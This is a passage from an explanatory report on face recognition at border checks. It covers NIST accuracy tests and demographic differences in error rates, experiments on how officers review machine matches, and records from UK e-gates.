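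Identification becomes less like verification as the gallery grows. Grother and colleagues also simulated an airport checkpoint that recognises anyone due to fly that day, with a gallery of 42,000. To keep the same FPIR, the FMR has to fall another hundredfold, to about 7 in a billion. Limiting a gallery to one flight therefore reduces mismatches as well as the amount of data used.

### Who bears each error

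A genuine traveller whom a gate refuses usually loses a few minutes, but sometimes the consequences come later. If the boarding camera fails to recognise a visitor on a visa and she boards on her papers, she may not know that anything went wrong, but the border agency's only evidence that she left is the airline's passenger list. Grother and colleagues note that this may lead the agency to inquire whether she overstayed.

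A traveller wrongly matched to a listed person has a harder time proving the mistake than one wrongly rejected by an e-gate. The rejected traveller has to show that the passport is hers, and she can use the passport itself, her signature, her other documents and her answers about the journey. The wrongly matched traveller has to show that he isn't the listed person, and a genuine passport in another name may not be enough, since officers know that wanted people travel under false identities.

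The person impersonated is usually somewhere else. She may be the owner of a stolen passport or a passenger further back in the boarding queue. If the software mistakes the man in front for her, it may fail to recognise her when her turn comes, because the system has already boarded her. On visits to five airports in June 2019, one of the NIST researchers saw cameras mistake passengers for one another and match airline staff near the gate to passengers. Airline staff can usually correct these errors on the spot, but nobody there can correct the false crossing record created when someone uses a stolen passport if the owner doesn't know about it.

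Error counts do not measure harm. Suppose an officer clears each of the 500 rejected travellers in three minutes, and each of the 10 people with a false watchlist alert spends two hours answering questions. Innocent people then lose 25 hours a day at the gates and 20 to the watchlist. Few people would consider these losses similar, since one group has waited in a queue and the other has been under suspicion.

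### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that most search algorithms work this way but a significant minority don't. Some arrange the templates in a graph or index and compare the new face with only part of the gallery. Others adjust each score in light of the rest of the gallery, so that the FPIR stays roughly constant as N grows. For these algorithms, the example's estimate of 1,000 false alerts could be far too high, and only a test of the actual search would show it. NIST also notes that removing one person from a graph or index may not be simple, which matters for retention.

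The formula also uses a single FMR for everybody, but software confuses some groups more than others, and mostly confuses people of the same sex, age and origin with each other. The calculation can account for this by multiplying the FMR between the traveller's group and each group in the gallery by the number of people in that gallery group, then adding up the results. NIST gives a toy example with a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between the sexes. Among people who aren't in the gallery, a woman has about a 20% chance of a false match and a man has a 0.8% chance, although women make up only a fifth of the gallery.

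The makeup of a gallery can create a disparity even if the software has none in one-to-one use. Drozdowski and colleagues imagine two groups that each have an FMR of one in 2,000, with a rate of one in 100,000 when people from different groups are compared. By the formula, if 900 of the 1,000 people on a watchlist come from the first group, innocent people from that group get false alerts about six times as often as innocent people from the second. A watchlist made up largely of men from one region would likewise produce more false alerts for other men from that region. Manifest galleries have a similar problem, because East Asian passengers make up a larger share of a flight to Japan than of a random sample of travellers. Grother and colleagues filled each of their galleries with people from one region for this reason, which probably made their false positive rates higher than those of a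 more mixed gallery.

Drozdowski and colleagues also tested the formula with an open-source algorithm and a set of about 13,000 people. The formula usually predicted too many false positives. In a gallery of 1,000 people, half of them women, its prediction exceeded the measured rate by about 23 percentage points for women and 12 for men. It predicted too few for light-skinned people, possibly because the set contained some lookalikes. But it predicted the gaps between groups closely, so it is more useful for showing which groups will get more false alerts than for forecasting how many there will be, at least at the loose threshold they used, an overall FMR of one in 1,000.

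A larger gallery may also make each error more convincing, an effect the formula leaves out. Argueta, Bowyer and Dhar (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, studied police searches, in which investigators may put the software's best match into a photo lineup for a witness. When the match came from a larger gallery, witnesses were more likely to pick the wrong person and more confident that they were right.

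## What NIST's accuracy tests found

The calculations so far have mostly used invented error rates. NIST measures real ones by running companies' software on photographs from American border and visa records. In its tests, good software that searches a few hundred faces misses very few travellers, and the choice of software matters more than the number of faces searched. False matches are the bigger worry because, even in excellent photographs, software wrongly matches people in some groups far more often than people in others. These differences lead to false alerts when the software searches a large gallery.

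### How the tests work

Companies send NIST their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on the same photographs. The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes its two current branches. FRTE tests software that establishes identity, and FATE tests software that analyses photographs in other ways.

To test verification, NIST measures the FNMR on pairs of photographs of the same person, and the FMR on pairs of photographs of two people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. Scores from different developers' algorithms aren't comparable, so NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm produces the same FMR, by default one in a million, and then compares how many genuine pairs each algorithm rejects. To test identification, NIST searches a gallery for some people who are in it and others who aren't.

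The photographs vary in quality. NIST describes the visa photographs as high quality. Staff take them with a dedicated camera, and applicants face forward, without glasses, in good light. Border photographs are taken at the immigration desk, where travellers often turn their heads and a bright background can leave the face too dark. Kiosk photographs are even harder to match because nobody supervises the traveller. Neurotechnology, a company that enters the tests, says some border and kiosk photographs contain more than one face.

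NIST names its tests after the kinds of photographs it compares. The visa-border test is closest to an e-gate, which compares a posed passport photograph with a live one. The border-border test resembles a system that checks a traveller against a photograph from an earlier crossing.

### Leaders and the middle of the field in 2026

The top companies in the March 2026 update of the one-to-one results were much the same as in January's. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, CloudWalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. Iris ID, a newcomer, got its best result in the border-border test, ranking 112th among more than 350 algorithms. It wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million.

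A gate with that FNMR would reject about 1,080 of 100,000 genuine travellers at the first attempt, about twice as many as the example airport did at 0.5%. Gates set to Frontex's looser FMR of one in 1,000 would reject fewer.

An algorithm's rank also depends on the type of photograph. ROC's new algorithm had the fourth-lowest FNMR on police photographs and the fifth-lowest in the border-border test, but it came 14th when one of the two photographs showed a face turned by 45 degrees or more. Rank can also change between versions of an algorithm. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that a new version of one company's algorithm came 178th in the visa-border test in January 2026, while its predecessor had come 289th.

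IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition software, announced in August that it ranked first on visa and border photographs in the one-to-many tests. This is the company's own account of its results, and an agency can't tell from a first-place ranking how many travellers the software will miss.

### The 567 simulated flights

NIST's most detailed evidence about one-to-many checks at airports is the boarding simulation that Grother and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers didn't know which passengers had flown together, so they simulated 567 flights of 420 people each and filled the galleries with photographs taken when those people entered the United States. They then searched the galleries with 132,931 photographs from departures in 2018 and early 2019 (the figure is 127,258 in their account of the method).

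For any one flight, at most 420 of the departure photographs showed people on board. The researchers used the others to represent people not on the flight, which gave about 72 million searches that should have found no match. They set the threshold at the 21,575th highest score from these searches, which gave the FPIR of one in 3,333.

With one earlier photograph of each passenger, the best algorithm recognised everybody on 428 of the 567 flights. Grother and colleagues report that seven algorithms from 2020 and 2021 recognised at least 99.5% of travellers at the first attempt. With an average of six earlier photographs, the best algorithm recognised everybody on 545 flights, and algorithms from at least 18 developers passed 99.5%. A 2007 US law calls for 97% of travellers' exits to be verified, and almost all of the 29 algorithms met that figure in the simulation.

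The gap between algorithms was wide. The table gives the percentage of travellers whom some of them failed to recognise:

| Algorithm | Date submitted | 420 people, one photo each | 420 people, about six photos each | 42,000 people, one photo each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10 | February 2021 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| CloudWalk-HR-0 | February 2021 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Neurotechnology-8 | March 2021 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 4.12 |
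| NEC-3 | October 2018 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.78 |
| Neurotechnology-7 | October 2019 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 31.93 |
| NEC-0 | June 2018 | 18.85 | 15.41 | 91.97 |

In the first column, VisionLabs-10 would fail to recognise about one passenger every two flights. NEC-3 would miss five or six per flight, and NEC-0 would miss 79.

NEC's results matter because the company supplied the matching software for the American system. In NIST's searches of police photographs, NEC-3 was the most accurate algorithm in 2018 and still among the top five in 2021. On departure photographs, it made about ten times as many errors as VisionLabs-10. An agency that relied on the police-photograph rankings could therefore have chosen software that was much less accurate on departure photographs. Grother and colleagues assumed that NEC had improved its software since.

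Grother and colleagues report that error rates with the checkpoint galleries of 42,000 people were often three times higher than with single-flight galleries, but still sometimes below 1%. They kept the false positive identification rate (FPIR) the same, so the larger gallery led to more missed travellers. NEC-3's error rate rose by about two-fifths, while Neurotechnology-7's rose sixteenfold. If 42,000 people passed the checkpoint in a day, CloudWalk's algorithm would miss about 180 of them and Neurotechnology-7 more than 13,000. Neurotechnology's next version would miss about 1,700.

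In the simulation, increasing the number of stored photographs per traveller from one to about six cut NEC-3's error rate from 1.29% to 0.99%. Replacing NEC-3 with VisionLabs-10 and keeping only one photograph cut it to 0.13%. NEC-3 may have gained little because of the way NIST supplied the extra photographs, and newer algorithms gained much more from them. Still, an agency that runs old software can get most of the improvement by replacing it, without keeping more photographs of travellers.

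### What has changed since 2021

The ranking is out of date. CloudWalk and Paravision, which did well in the simulation, were still among the leaders in 2026, but ROC, then called Rank One, came only 20th of 29 in 2021 when each passenger had one stored photograph. The best algorithms now handle poor photographs better, according to NIST's December 2025 summary.

The conclusion that software matters more than gallery size has held up. Iris ID's 2026 algorithm rejected 1.08% of genuine travellers when it compared one border photograph with one other. VisionLabs-10, five years older, missed 0.13% when it searched 420 faces. The two tests were about equally strict, since the simulated flights required a false match rate of about one in 1.4 million. They used different photographs, so the eightfold difference is approximate, but it is large enough to show that requiring one-to-one checks doesn't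 guarantee fewer rejected travellers than a well-run search of one flight.

### Differences between groups

NIST's first large study of demographic differences, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), measured false non-matches by comparing 1.44 million pairs of visa and border photographs. Each pair showed one person, and the people photographed were born in 24 countries. The number of pairs ranged from about 2,000 for Somalia to about 293,000 for Mexico, so the rates for some countries are much less certain than for others. Results also varied widely between algorithms. A chart with a scale up to 3% could show every group's false non-match rate for one developer's algorithm, but another's needed a scale up to 100%.

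Grother's *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (2022) condenses the 2019 findings. Differences between demographic groups in the false non-match rate were small when travellers cooperated with the camera, while differences in the false match rate were "massive". Women had higher rates of both errors. False matches were more common among people from East Asia and Africa, although some Chinese algorithms produced more among Europeans. Some one-to-many algorithms showed only small differences in false positives between groups.

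In a newer example, a Canon algorithm from 2021 searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. The threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000 searches using photographs of men aged 30 to 45. For women, the rate was between about one in 140 and one in 33, depending on their age.

NIST's current table for one-to-one software divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. For each algorithm, it lists the groups with the lowest and highest FMR, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of three in 100,000. Every comparison uses two good frontal portraits of people from the same group. NIST last updated the table in March 2025.

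The ratio between the worst and best groups can mislead because it ignores the other 48. NIST's report 8429, published in 2022, therefore proposed summary measures that include every group. One divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Another is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality and which is zero when every group has the same rate. An international standard adopted in 2024 requires both. For an algorithm tested on only two groups, with FMRs of one in 16,000 and one in 72, the worst rate would be about 222 times the best but only about 15 times the geometric mean. A company could accurately quote either figure, so a buyer needs to know which one it is using.

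In NIST's December 2025 slides, one Innovatrics algorithm had a false match rate of about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Innovatrics was among the most accurate developers in the 2026 ranking, so a developer can rank high overall even if its algorithm's false match rates differ widely between groups.

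### Why good photographs don't prevent false matches

Developers train algorithms to tell faces apart using photographs, and this training can cause problems that have nothing to do with the camera. If few of the photographs show people from some region, the software may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from there, and more of those pairs will pass a fixed threshold. NIST also points out that developers haven't trained their algorithms to equalise false match rates between groups.

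Critics say NIST's test photographs are better than those taken in real conditions. NIST accepts that it does not have examples of every kind of bad photograph, but replies that false match rates differ between demographic groups even with good ones. Poor photographs could make the differences larger or smaller, depending on the algorithm.

False non-matches depend more on lighting and camera height, which can also create differences between groups, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin. In June 2019, one of the NIST researchers watched boarding and saw children stand on tiptoe, unprompted and sometimes successfully, to reach a camera mounted more than five feet up. An agency can reduce these errors with lamps and adjustable cameras, but to make false match rates more even between groups, it has to change the software or the threshold.

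A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, because it can't adjust the threshold for each person. NIST recommends choosing the threshold that limits false positives for the worst-affected group, but the software will then miss more genuine matches in every group. An algorithm that gives generally high scores to pairs of faces from one group can favour that group at an e-gate, by rejecting fewer of its rightful passport holders, and harm it at a watchlist camera, by wrongly flagging more of its members. It also accepts more of that group's impostors at the e-gate. Women didn't fit this pattern in the 2019 tests, where they had more false positives and more false negatives.

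### From error rates to travellers

Suppose 100,000 travellers from each of the two groups in the Innovatrics example pass a one-to-one gate, and one in each group is an impostor with the passport of somebody from the same group. Then suppose that an agency searches a watchlist for the same travellers, that the list contains ten people from each group, and that the software never confuses people from different groups. With NIST's two rates, the results would be:

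| | Polish men aged 20 to 35 | Nigerian women over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| FMR | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 72 |
| Chance that the gate accepts the impostor | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Innocent travellers whom the watchlist search flags | about 60 | about 13,000 |
| The same, if a stricter threshold makes both rates 100 times lower | fewer than 1 | about 140 |

The 222-fold difference hardly affects anybody at the gate, because impostors are rare and the gate would stop an impostor almost every time, even among the Nigerian women. The search exposes every honest traveller to the same difference, and about one in eight of the Nigerian women would be flagged.

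No sensible agency would run a watchlist at this threshold, so the last row uses a stricter one. Alerts become rarer for both groups, but the older women still get almost all of them. The result assumes that both rates fall by the same proportion, which only a test could confirm.

NIST warns that one-to-many search can magnify demographic differences, and it has measured the effect in real searches. It built a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 people from Eastern Europe, East Asia, South Asia and West Africa, and searched it with visa-quality photographs. It set the threshold so that one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who weren't in the gallery produced a false positive. Among the results it singles out, the rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women, which would mean false positives in roughly 40% of their searches, and about 19 times higher for West African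 women.

Those last two figures differ mostly because the gallery contained about 94,000 East Asian women and 11,000 West African women. After dividing by the size of each group, a single comparison was about 60 times as likely to go wrong for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as likely for West African women.

Choosing better software can remove most of this disparity. Another algorithm in the same test had no group with a rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. According to NIST, some developers have worked on the differences since 2019, but leading algorithms in general still make errors unevenly across groups. Restricting borders to one-to-one checks therefore protects against this harm even if an agency buys poor software. An agency with a small gallery could get some of the same protection by testing its software on the groups it expects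 to search.

### What a laboratory can't measure

NIST tested prototypes from companies' research departments. A border agency may run an older version or a different product, at a threshold that NIST never tried. Agencies often use the threshold their supplier recommends, and the supplier may have calibrated it on a different mix of people from the airport's travellers. NIST had planned to test the algorithm and images that the American system used, but it dropped the plan after 2019 for several reasons, including the pandemic.

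The simulation also left out the choice of camera. In NIST (2021), the announcement of the results, Grother called cameras "an influential variable" and recommended further tests with the equipment in place. An agency may also add software to detect masks and printed photographs, and this software sometimes rejects genuine travellers. But the researchers counted single searches, and a real passenger can usually try again. Their galleries also lacked the posed portraits that the American system would normally have. The simulated rates could therefore be too high or too low.

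A more basic omission from NIST's error rate is travellers whom the camera never photographs, because each of the 132,931 searches started from a photograph. During the airport visits in June 2019, some cameras did not trigger, and others did so only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Sunglasses can cause the same problems. If a camera failed for 2% of passengers (an invented figure), about eight people on a flight of 420 would need a paper check. Matching errors by VisionLabs-10 would add about one more on every second flight, so better matching software could do very little to reduce the number of paper checks.

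Staff also affect the results. Grother and colleagues describe airline employees who send a passenger to the desk because the camera is having trouble, or because they expect it to, for example with somebody very tall. Others process some passengers on paper just to speed up boarding. An agency that subtracts the number of matches from the number of people on the manifest would count these passengers as recognition failures.

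The simulated galleries had another advantage over real ones because they included everybody on the flight. In practice, an agency may have no photograph of a first-time visitor, or of someone born in the country who travels on a foreign passport. It may also fail to find a passenger's photograph if the airline's manifest misspells her name or gives the surname she used before she married. No algorithm can recognise a person who isn't in the gallery. A gate that uses the passport chip avoids this problem because travellers bring their own reference photographs, but an accuracy test that starts from a complete gallery doesn't measure this practical advantage of verification.

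Mistakes in the records can also affect the tests. About 0.2% of the people in NIST's demographic gallery had photographs with conflicting entries for their sex. Some may have changed the sex they reported, and for others an entry may have been mistyped.

Measuring accuracy at a working border would fill only some of these gaps. In its laboratory tests, NIST knows who is in each photograph. At a gate, an agency can count the people it turned away and check their documents, but it can't count the impostors whom both the software and the officers missed.

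## Experiments on officers who review the machine's result

An officer's review is the usual safeguard when a gate rejects a traveller or a search returns a name. Experiments suggest this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Most people, including some professionals, are bad at matching strangers' faces, and their judgements shift towards the answer the software has already given. Nearly all of this research concerns one-to-one checks.

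### Who gets sent to an officer

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sends volunteers through mock checkpoints to see how often face recognition works. NIST's tests start with stored photographs, but the DHS tests also cover the camera and the person walking towards it. This is known as a "scenario evaluation" in the international testing standard, according to *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024).

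At the 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, 575 volunteers walked through the test in groups of two or four, according to MeriTalk's *DHS report facial rec results promising despite tech issues*. DHS paired four camera systems with ten matching algorithms. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reported that the systems had to photograph people who had opted in, avoid bystanders and match the faces correctly. Defense Daily reported that 17 of the 40 combinations met DHS's target for identifying people.

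DHS also staged one-to-one checks with more than 1,600 volunteers in 2023 and 2024 to test the CAT-2, a unit that checks passengers' identity at American airport security. According to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), face capture and face matching each succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the whole check took 23 seconds on average. Black volunteers had the lowest matching success, at 98%, though DHS found no significant differences between groups.

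In DHS tests of face matching for Customs and Border Protection, the lowest success rate for any group was 97%, but ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that DHS designed the test to detect gaps of 5% or more. The test could therefore miss smaller gaps that matter to travellers. If the software failed for 1% of one group and 4% of another, members of the second group would be four times as likely to be sent to an officer. Slides by Sirotin (2022), who works on the staged tests, show that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, while the median system missed the DHS target for volunteers with darker skin.

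### Passport officers and strangers' faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. These officers decide on passport applications and aren't border guards, but they compare faces with photographs every day. In the live test, 34 students brought numbered cards to 30 of the officers at their desks. The officer typed in the number, and a laptop showed a photograph of either the student or a similar-looking student for ten seconds. The students didn't know which photograph the officer saw, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether it matched.

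The officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers seldom learn whether their decisions were right.

The task was easier than a real passport check. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from 17 students of the same sex, whereas an impostor can search more widely for a suitable passport.

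Two years later, the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs, some from official identity documents. The two groups recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person. The officers took longer than the students and were no more accurate overall. On a standard face-matching test, officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

At the example airport, the gates reject 500 genuine travellers and one impostor a day. If officers judged only by the photograph and made errors at the rates found in the live test, they would doubt about 30 of the genuine travellers and let the impostor through about one day in seven. At the error rate for older photographs, they would doubt about 145 genuine travellers. The real numbers could be higher, since the faces a gate rejects are probably harder to match than average. Officers can clear most of these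 people only because they have more information than the photograph.

### When the software answers first

An officer at a border usually knows what the software decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what that knowledge does. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed one person or two. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them it came from a computer or from another person. Each pair carried the wrong label for half of these volunteers, so the labels contained no useful information. They changed the answers anyway:

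| What the volunteer saw | Pairs of different people judged the same | Pairs of one person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

One explanation would be that people look less carefully once they have an answer. Howard and colleagues tested this by separating two quantities. If H is the share of genuine pairs that people accept, F is the share of false pairs that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

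d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell pairs showing the same person from pairs showing different people. The criterion, c, measures how alike two faces must look before people call them the same. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The criterion differed clearly, at 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label, so the volunteers required less resemblance after reading "same person". It made no difference whether they thought the label came from a computer or a human.

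Real software is right far more often than those labels were, so following it usually helps. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the 92.3% they would have scored by copying the system. They overruled some correct verdicts and often accepted wrong ones. A third of those who had been guessing switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one, compared with 7% of those who had been "definitely" sure.

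The software helped people most when they had only two seconds to look. Hua and colleagues also expected people to accept more of the machine's errors when rushed, but found no clear evidence of this. The experiment included only two machine errors at each speed, so it could easily have missed the effect.

Other experiments found the same main result. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often missed the system's errors, even on pairs that more than 89% of people had judged correctly. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 participants. In the first, wrong advice left people less accurate than no advice at all. In the third, also showing people the software's similarity rating made them more certain of their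 decisions but no better at rejecting bad advice.

These experiments score only the comparison of two faces. An officer can also notice a mask, a bandage or an implausible story, so the results don't show that gates would work better without officers. People also vary widely in how well they compare faces. A few of White's officers made no errors on some tests, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing earns 50%. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found a skilled subgroup who did better with the machine's help than either they or the machine did alone. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for their skill at comparing faces, since the officers' existing training hadn't helped.

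### Stricter thresholds leave harder mistakes

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, tested people on errors that real software makes. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as similar, without revealing the software's verdict. The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs as matches when the pairs came from a loose setting, with a false match rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. This rose to 21% at the strictest setting, with a rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

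A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors in total. In a million comparisons of strangers, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers like these would miss about 85. A rate of one in 100,000 produces 10, of which they would miss about two. But reviewers are less likely to notice each false match made at the stricter threshold, because only the closest lookalikes are left. This matters most for searches, because they use stricter thresholds.

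The volunteers accepted a smaller share of wrong photographs than White's officers, who accepted 14%, but they also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. Nine of the 12 pairs each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". The researchers had also chosen the genuine pairs that were hardest for the software.

The choice of software also affected how well reviewers caught errors. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, yet volunteers missed nearly twice as many of one algorithm's errors as of another's. An agency that picks software by accuracy ranking alone wouldn't know how often reviewers would miss the software's errors.

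A one-to-one check can pass the wrong person if the passport photo is a morph of two faces, and reviewers may see nothing wrong with the match.

### A rejection and a hit

No study has directly tested whether officers behave differently when they review a failed e-gate check than when they review a search result. After a failed e-gate check, the officer knows that the software could not match the traveller to her own passport. With a search result, the officer may have a name, a photograph and a record of what that person is supposed to have done.

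The closest experiment on how a person's record affects the reviewer comes from policing. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a robber with three faces that a search had supposedly returned. They assigned descriptions to the faces at random, presenting one as a man with convictions for similar crimes, one as a man who was in prison at the time, and one as a military veteran. None of them was the robber. Of the 84 participants who chose a candidate, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the veteran.

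In a separate task, the researchers gave the candidates random confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the face with the highest score looked most like the suspect, but they were no more likely to pick it. A record may therefore sway people more than a score does, but the study can't confirm this, because the faces in one task were all Black, those in the other were all white, and most of the participants were white.

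Searches also produce harder comparisons. Howard and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people compared a face with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm and got fewer than 70% right.

Together, these results suggest that a false hit is harder for a traveller to clear up than a false rejection. A "same person" label makes people accept more false pairs, a criminal record attracts suspicion, and the search has already picked out someone who looks like the traveller. After a rejection, officers may instead lean towards accepting the traveller. Howard and colleagues suggest that officers who see many rejections with innocent explanations could get into the habit of overruling them. This would help genuine travellers but also the rare impostor.

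This inference may be wrong, because officers may learn to dismiss watchlist alerts too if nearly all of them are false. A direct test would show border officers the same pairs of faces, but tell one group that a gate had rejected the traveller, tell another that a search had returned a name, and add a record for a third. Researchers could then see how much of the difference came from the kind of check and how much from the record.

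### Judging the faces before the file

Hua and colleagues point to earlier research in which people and algorithms judged faces separately, and combining their answers with a statistical rule gave better results than either alone. The gain depends on the person answering without knowing what the software decided.

Hiding the machine's result from the officer is awkward at an e-gate, because a traveller sent to the officer's desk has usually just failed the check. An agency could disguise this by also sending over some travellers whom the gate had accepted, though this would delay them. Hiding the result is easier in an identification search, because a reviewer in another room could compare the two photographs before anyone approaches the traveller.

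Stewart and Kukucka recommend something similar for the police. The reviewer would see the score and biographical details only after recording a decision, or not at all. They also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, so that a careless reviewer sometimes picks someone who can't be the suspect. A border agency could copy both ideas, but it would have to withhold the name and record from the person who compares the faces, even if another officer needs them.

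### What the experiments leave out

Impostors are far more common in the laboratory than at a border. They made up about half of White's trials and three-quarters of Edakoth's. Kokje and colleagues went as low as 5%, or two pairs in 40, but at the example airport only one in 501 travellers is an impostor, even among those the machine rejects. Participants in Kokje's experiment were no less accurate overall when mismatches were rare, but they were more inclined to answer "match". Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found the same tendency when 10% of pairs were mismatches. With so few mismatches, the results also depend heavily on which faces the researchers chose.

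Most experiments still use cropped faces on a plain background, but some simulate queues or crowds. In *Body Language Influences on Facial Identification at Passport Control* (2020), participants wore virtual reality headsets and sat in a passport booth while animated travellers lined up and walked over one by one. *Queues, crowds, and angry mobs* (2023) used a virtual airport to study crowds as a distraction.

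These experiments hardly test the effects of fatigue. Howard's volunteers typically finished within 15 minutes, Edakoth's within 10, and Hua's in about 22 on average. None of them had spent six hours at a desk with a line of passengers waiting. Only White's study tested people who match faces for a living.

Wrong answers in these studies had no real consequences for travellers, such as a missed flight or a night in detention. Real consequences might make officers more careful, but they might also make them defer more to the machine, since an officer may have to explain wrongly overruling a watchlist alert but not holding an innocent traveller for two hours. The experiments record whether a participant answered "same" or "different", but not how long an officer would keep the traveller, what they would ask or what they would write in the file.

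## Operating records of gates that compare a face with a passport chip

Britain's e-gates handled more than 58 million travellers in 2019, comparing each traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, knows what share of travellers the gates sent to an officer but doesn't publish the figure. Inspectors have published much more about queues, breakdowns and passengers who got through by accident than about how often the gates make mistakes in comparing faces.

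Vision-Box, which supplied the gates, gave Neal the figure of 58 million. The Home Office counted 293 gates in June 2026, in a written answer to the UK Parliament (2026), up from 263 in early 2021.

The Home Office wanted 80% of eligible passengers to use the gates. From 2018 until the pandemic, the national average was between 70% and 80%, but at Glasgow it was much lower. Officers there blamed families with children too young for the gates and older passengers who asked for a desk. These passengers don't count as rejections because they never try the gate. If people who expect trouble avoid the gates, the rejection rate will be lower than if everybody had to use them.

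### Why a gate sends someone to an officer

Many of the reasons a gate rejects travellers have nothing to do with their faces. The government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* requires travellers to be at least eight years old and 120 cm tall, to carry a biometric passport from one of the listed countries or belong to a registered traveller scheme, and to have permission to enter. Dann's *Border Force letter about eGates*, the standard reply to travellers who write in about the gates, also lists unreadable chips and passports placed wrongly on the reader.

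| Reason for referral | Part played by the face comparison |
|---|---|
| The live face scores below the threshold against the chip photograph | This is the biometric rejection |
| A hat, sunglasses or a mask hides part of the face | The comparison may fail, but the traveller can remove the cause |
| The passport is damaged or badly placed, or its chip won't read | None |
| The traveller's name or passport number produces an alert | None |
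| The traveller has no travel authorisation or visa linked to the passport | None |
| The traveller is too young, too short, of the wrong nationality or carrying an identity card | None |

Biometric Update's *UK dependence on biographic info causing delays at biometric airport egates* reports a 2019 complaint by industry analyst Maxine Most that the gates kept rejecting travellers whose names matched those of suspects. A Home Office spokeswoman replied that the checks did not rely on names alone.

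A rejected traveller may not find out which of these reasons applied. In *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, the government warns that, for national security reasons, Border Force, which staffs passport control, can't always explain a referral in detail.

The mix of reasons for referral also changes over time. The UK government's *Border and immigration systems* set February 2026 as the date when Border Force would start enforcing the electronic travel authorisation, which visitors who don't need a visa must obtain before they travel. Since then, some visitors with valid passports and matching faces will have failed at the gates because they lacked this permission. The total referral rate could therefore have risen in 2026 even if the face comparison improved, so a useful figure would have to separate the reasons.

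### The rate the Home Office keeps to itself

Neal writes that Fujitsu, which ran the link between the gates and the watchlist, sent the Home Office weekly and monthly reports showing, for each port, how many passengers used the gates, how many got through, and the number and percentage referred to an officer. Vision-Box sent separate monthly reports with data from the gates themselves.

Economy Class and Beyond's *Investigation UK ePassport gates some interesting numbers and interesting data withheld* (2019) describes a freedom of information request for the rate. The government released how many people used the gates but not how many were accepted or rejected, because it thought those figures could harm crime prevention and immigration controls. In its June 2026 answer to Parliament, the Home Office declined on similar grounds to break down the number of gates, although Neal had published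 a table of gates at each terminal in 2022.

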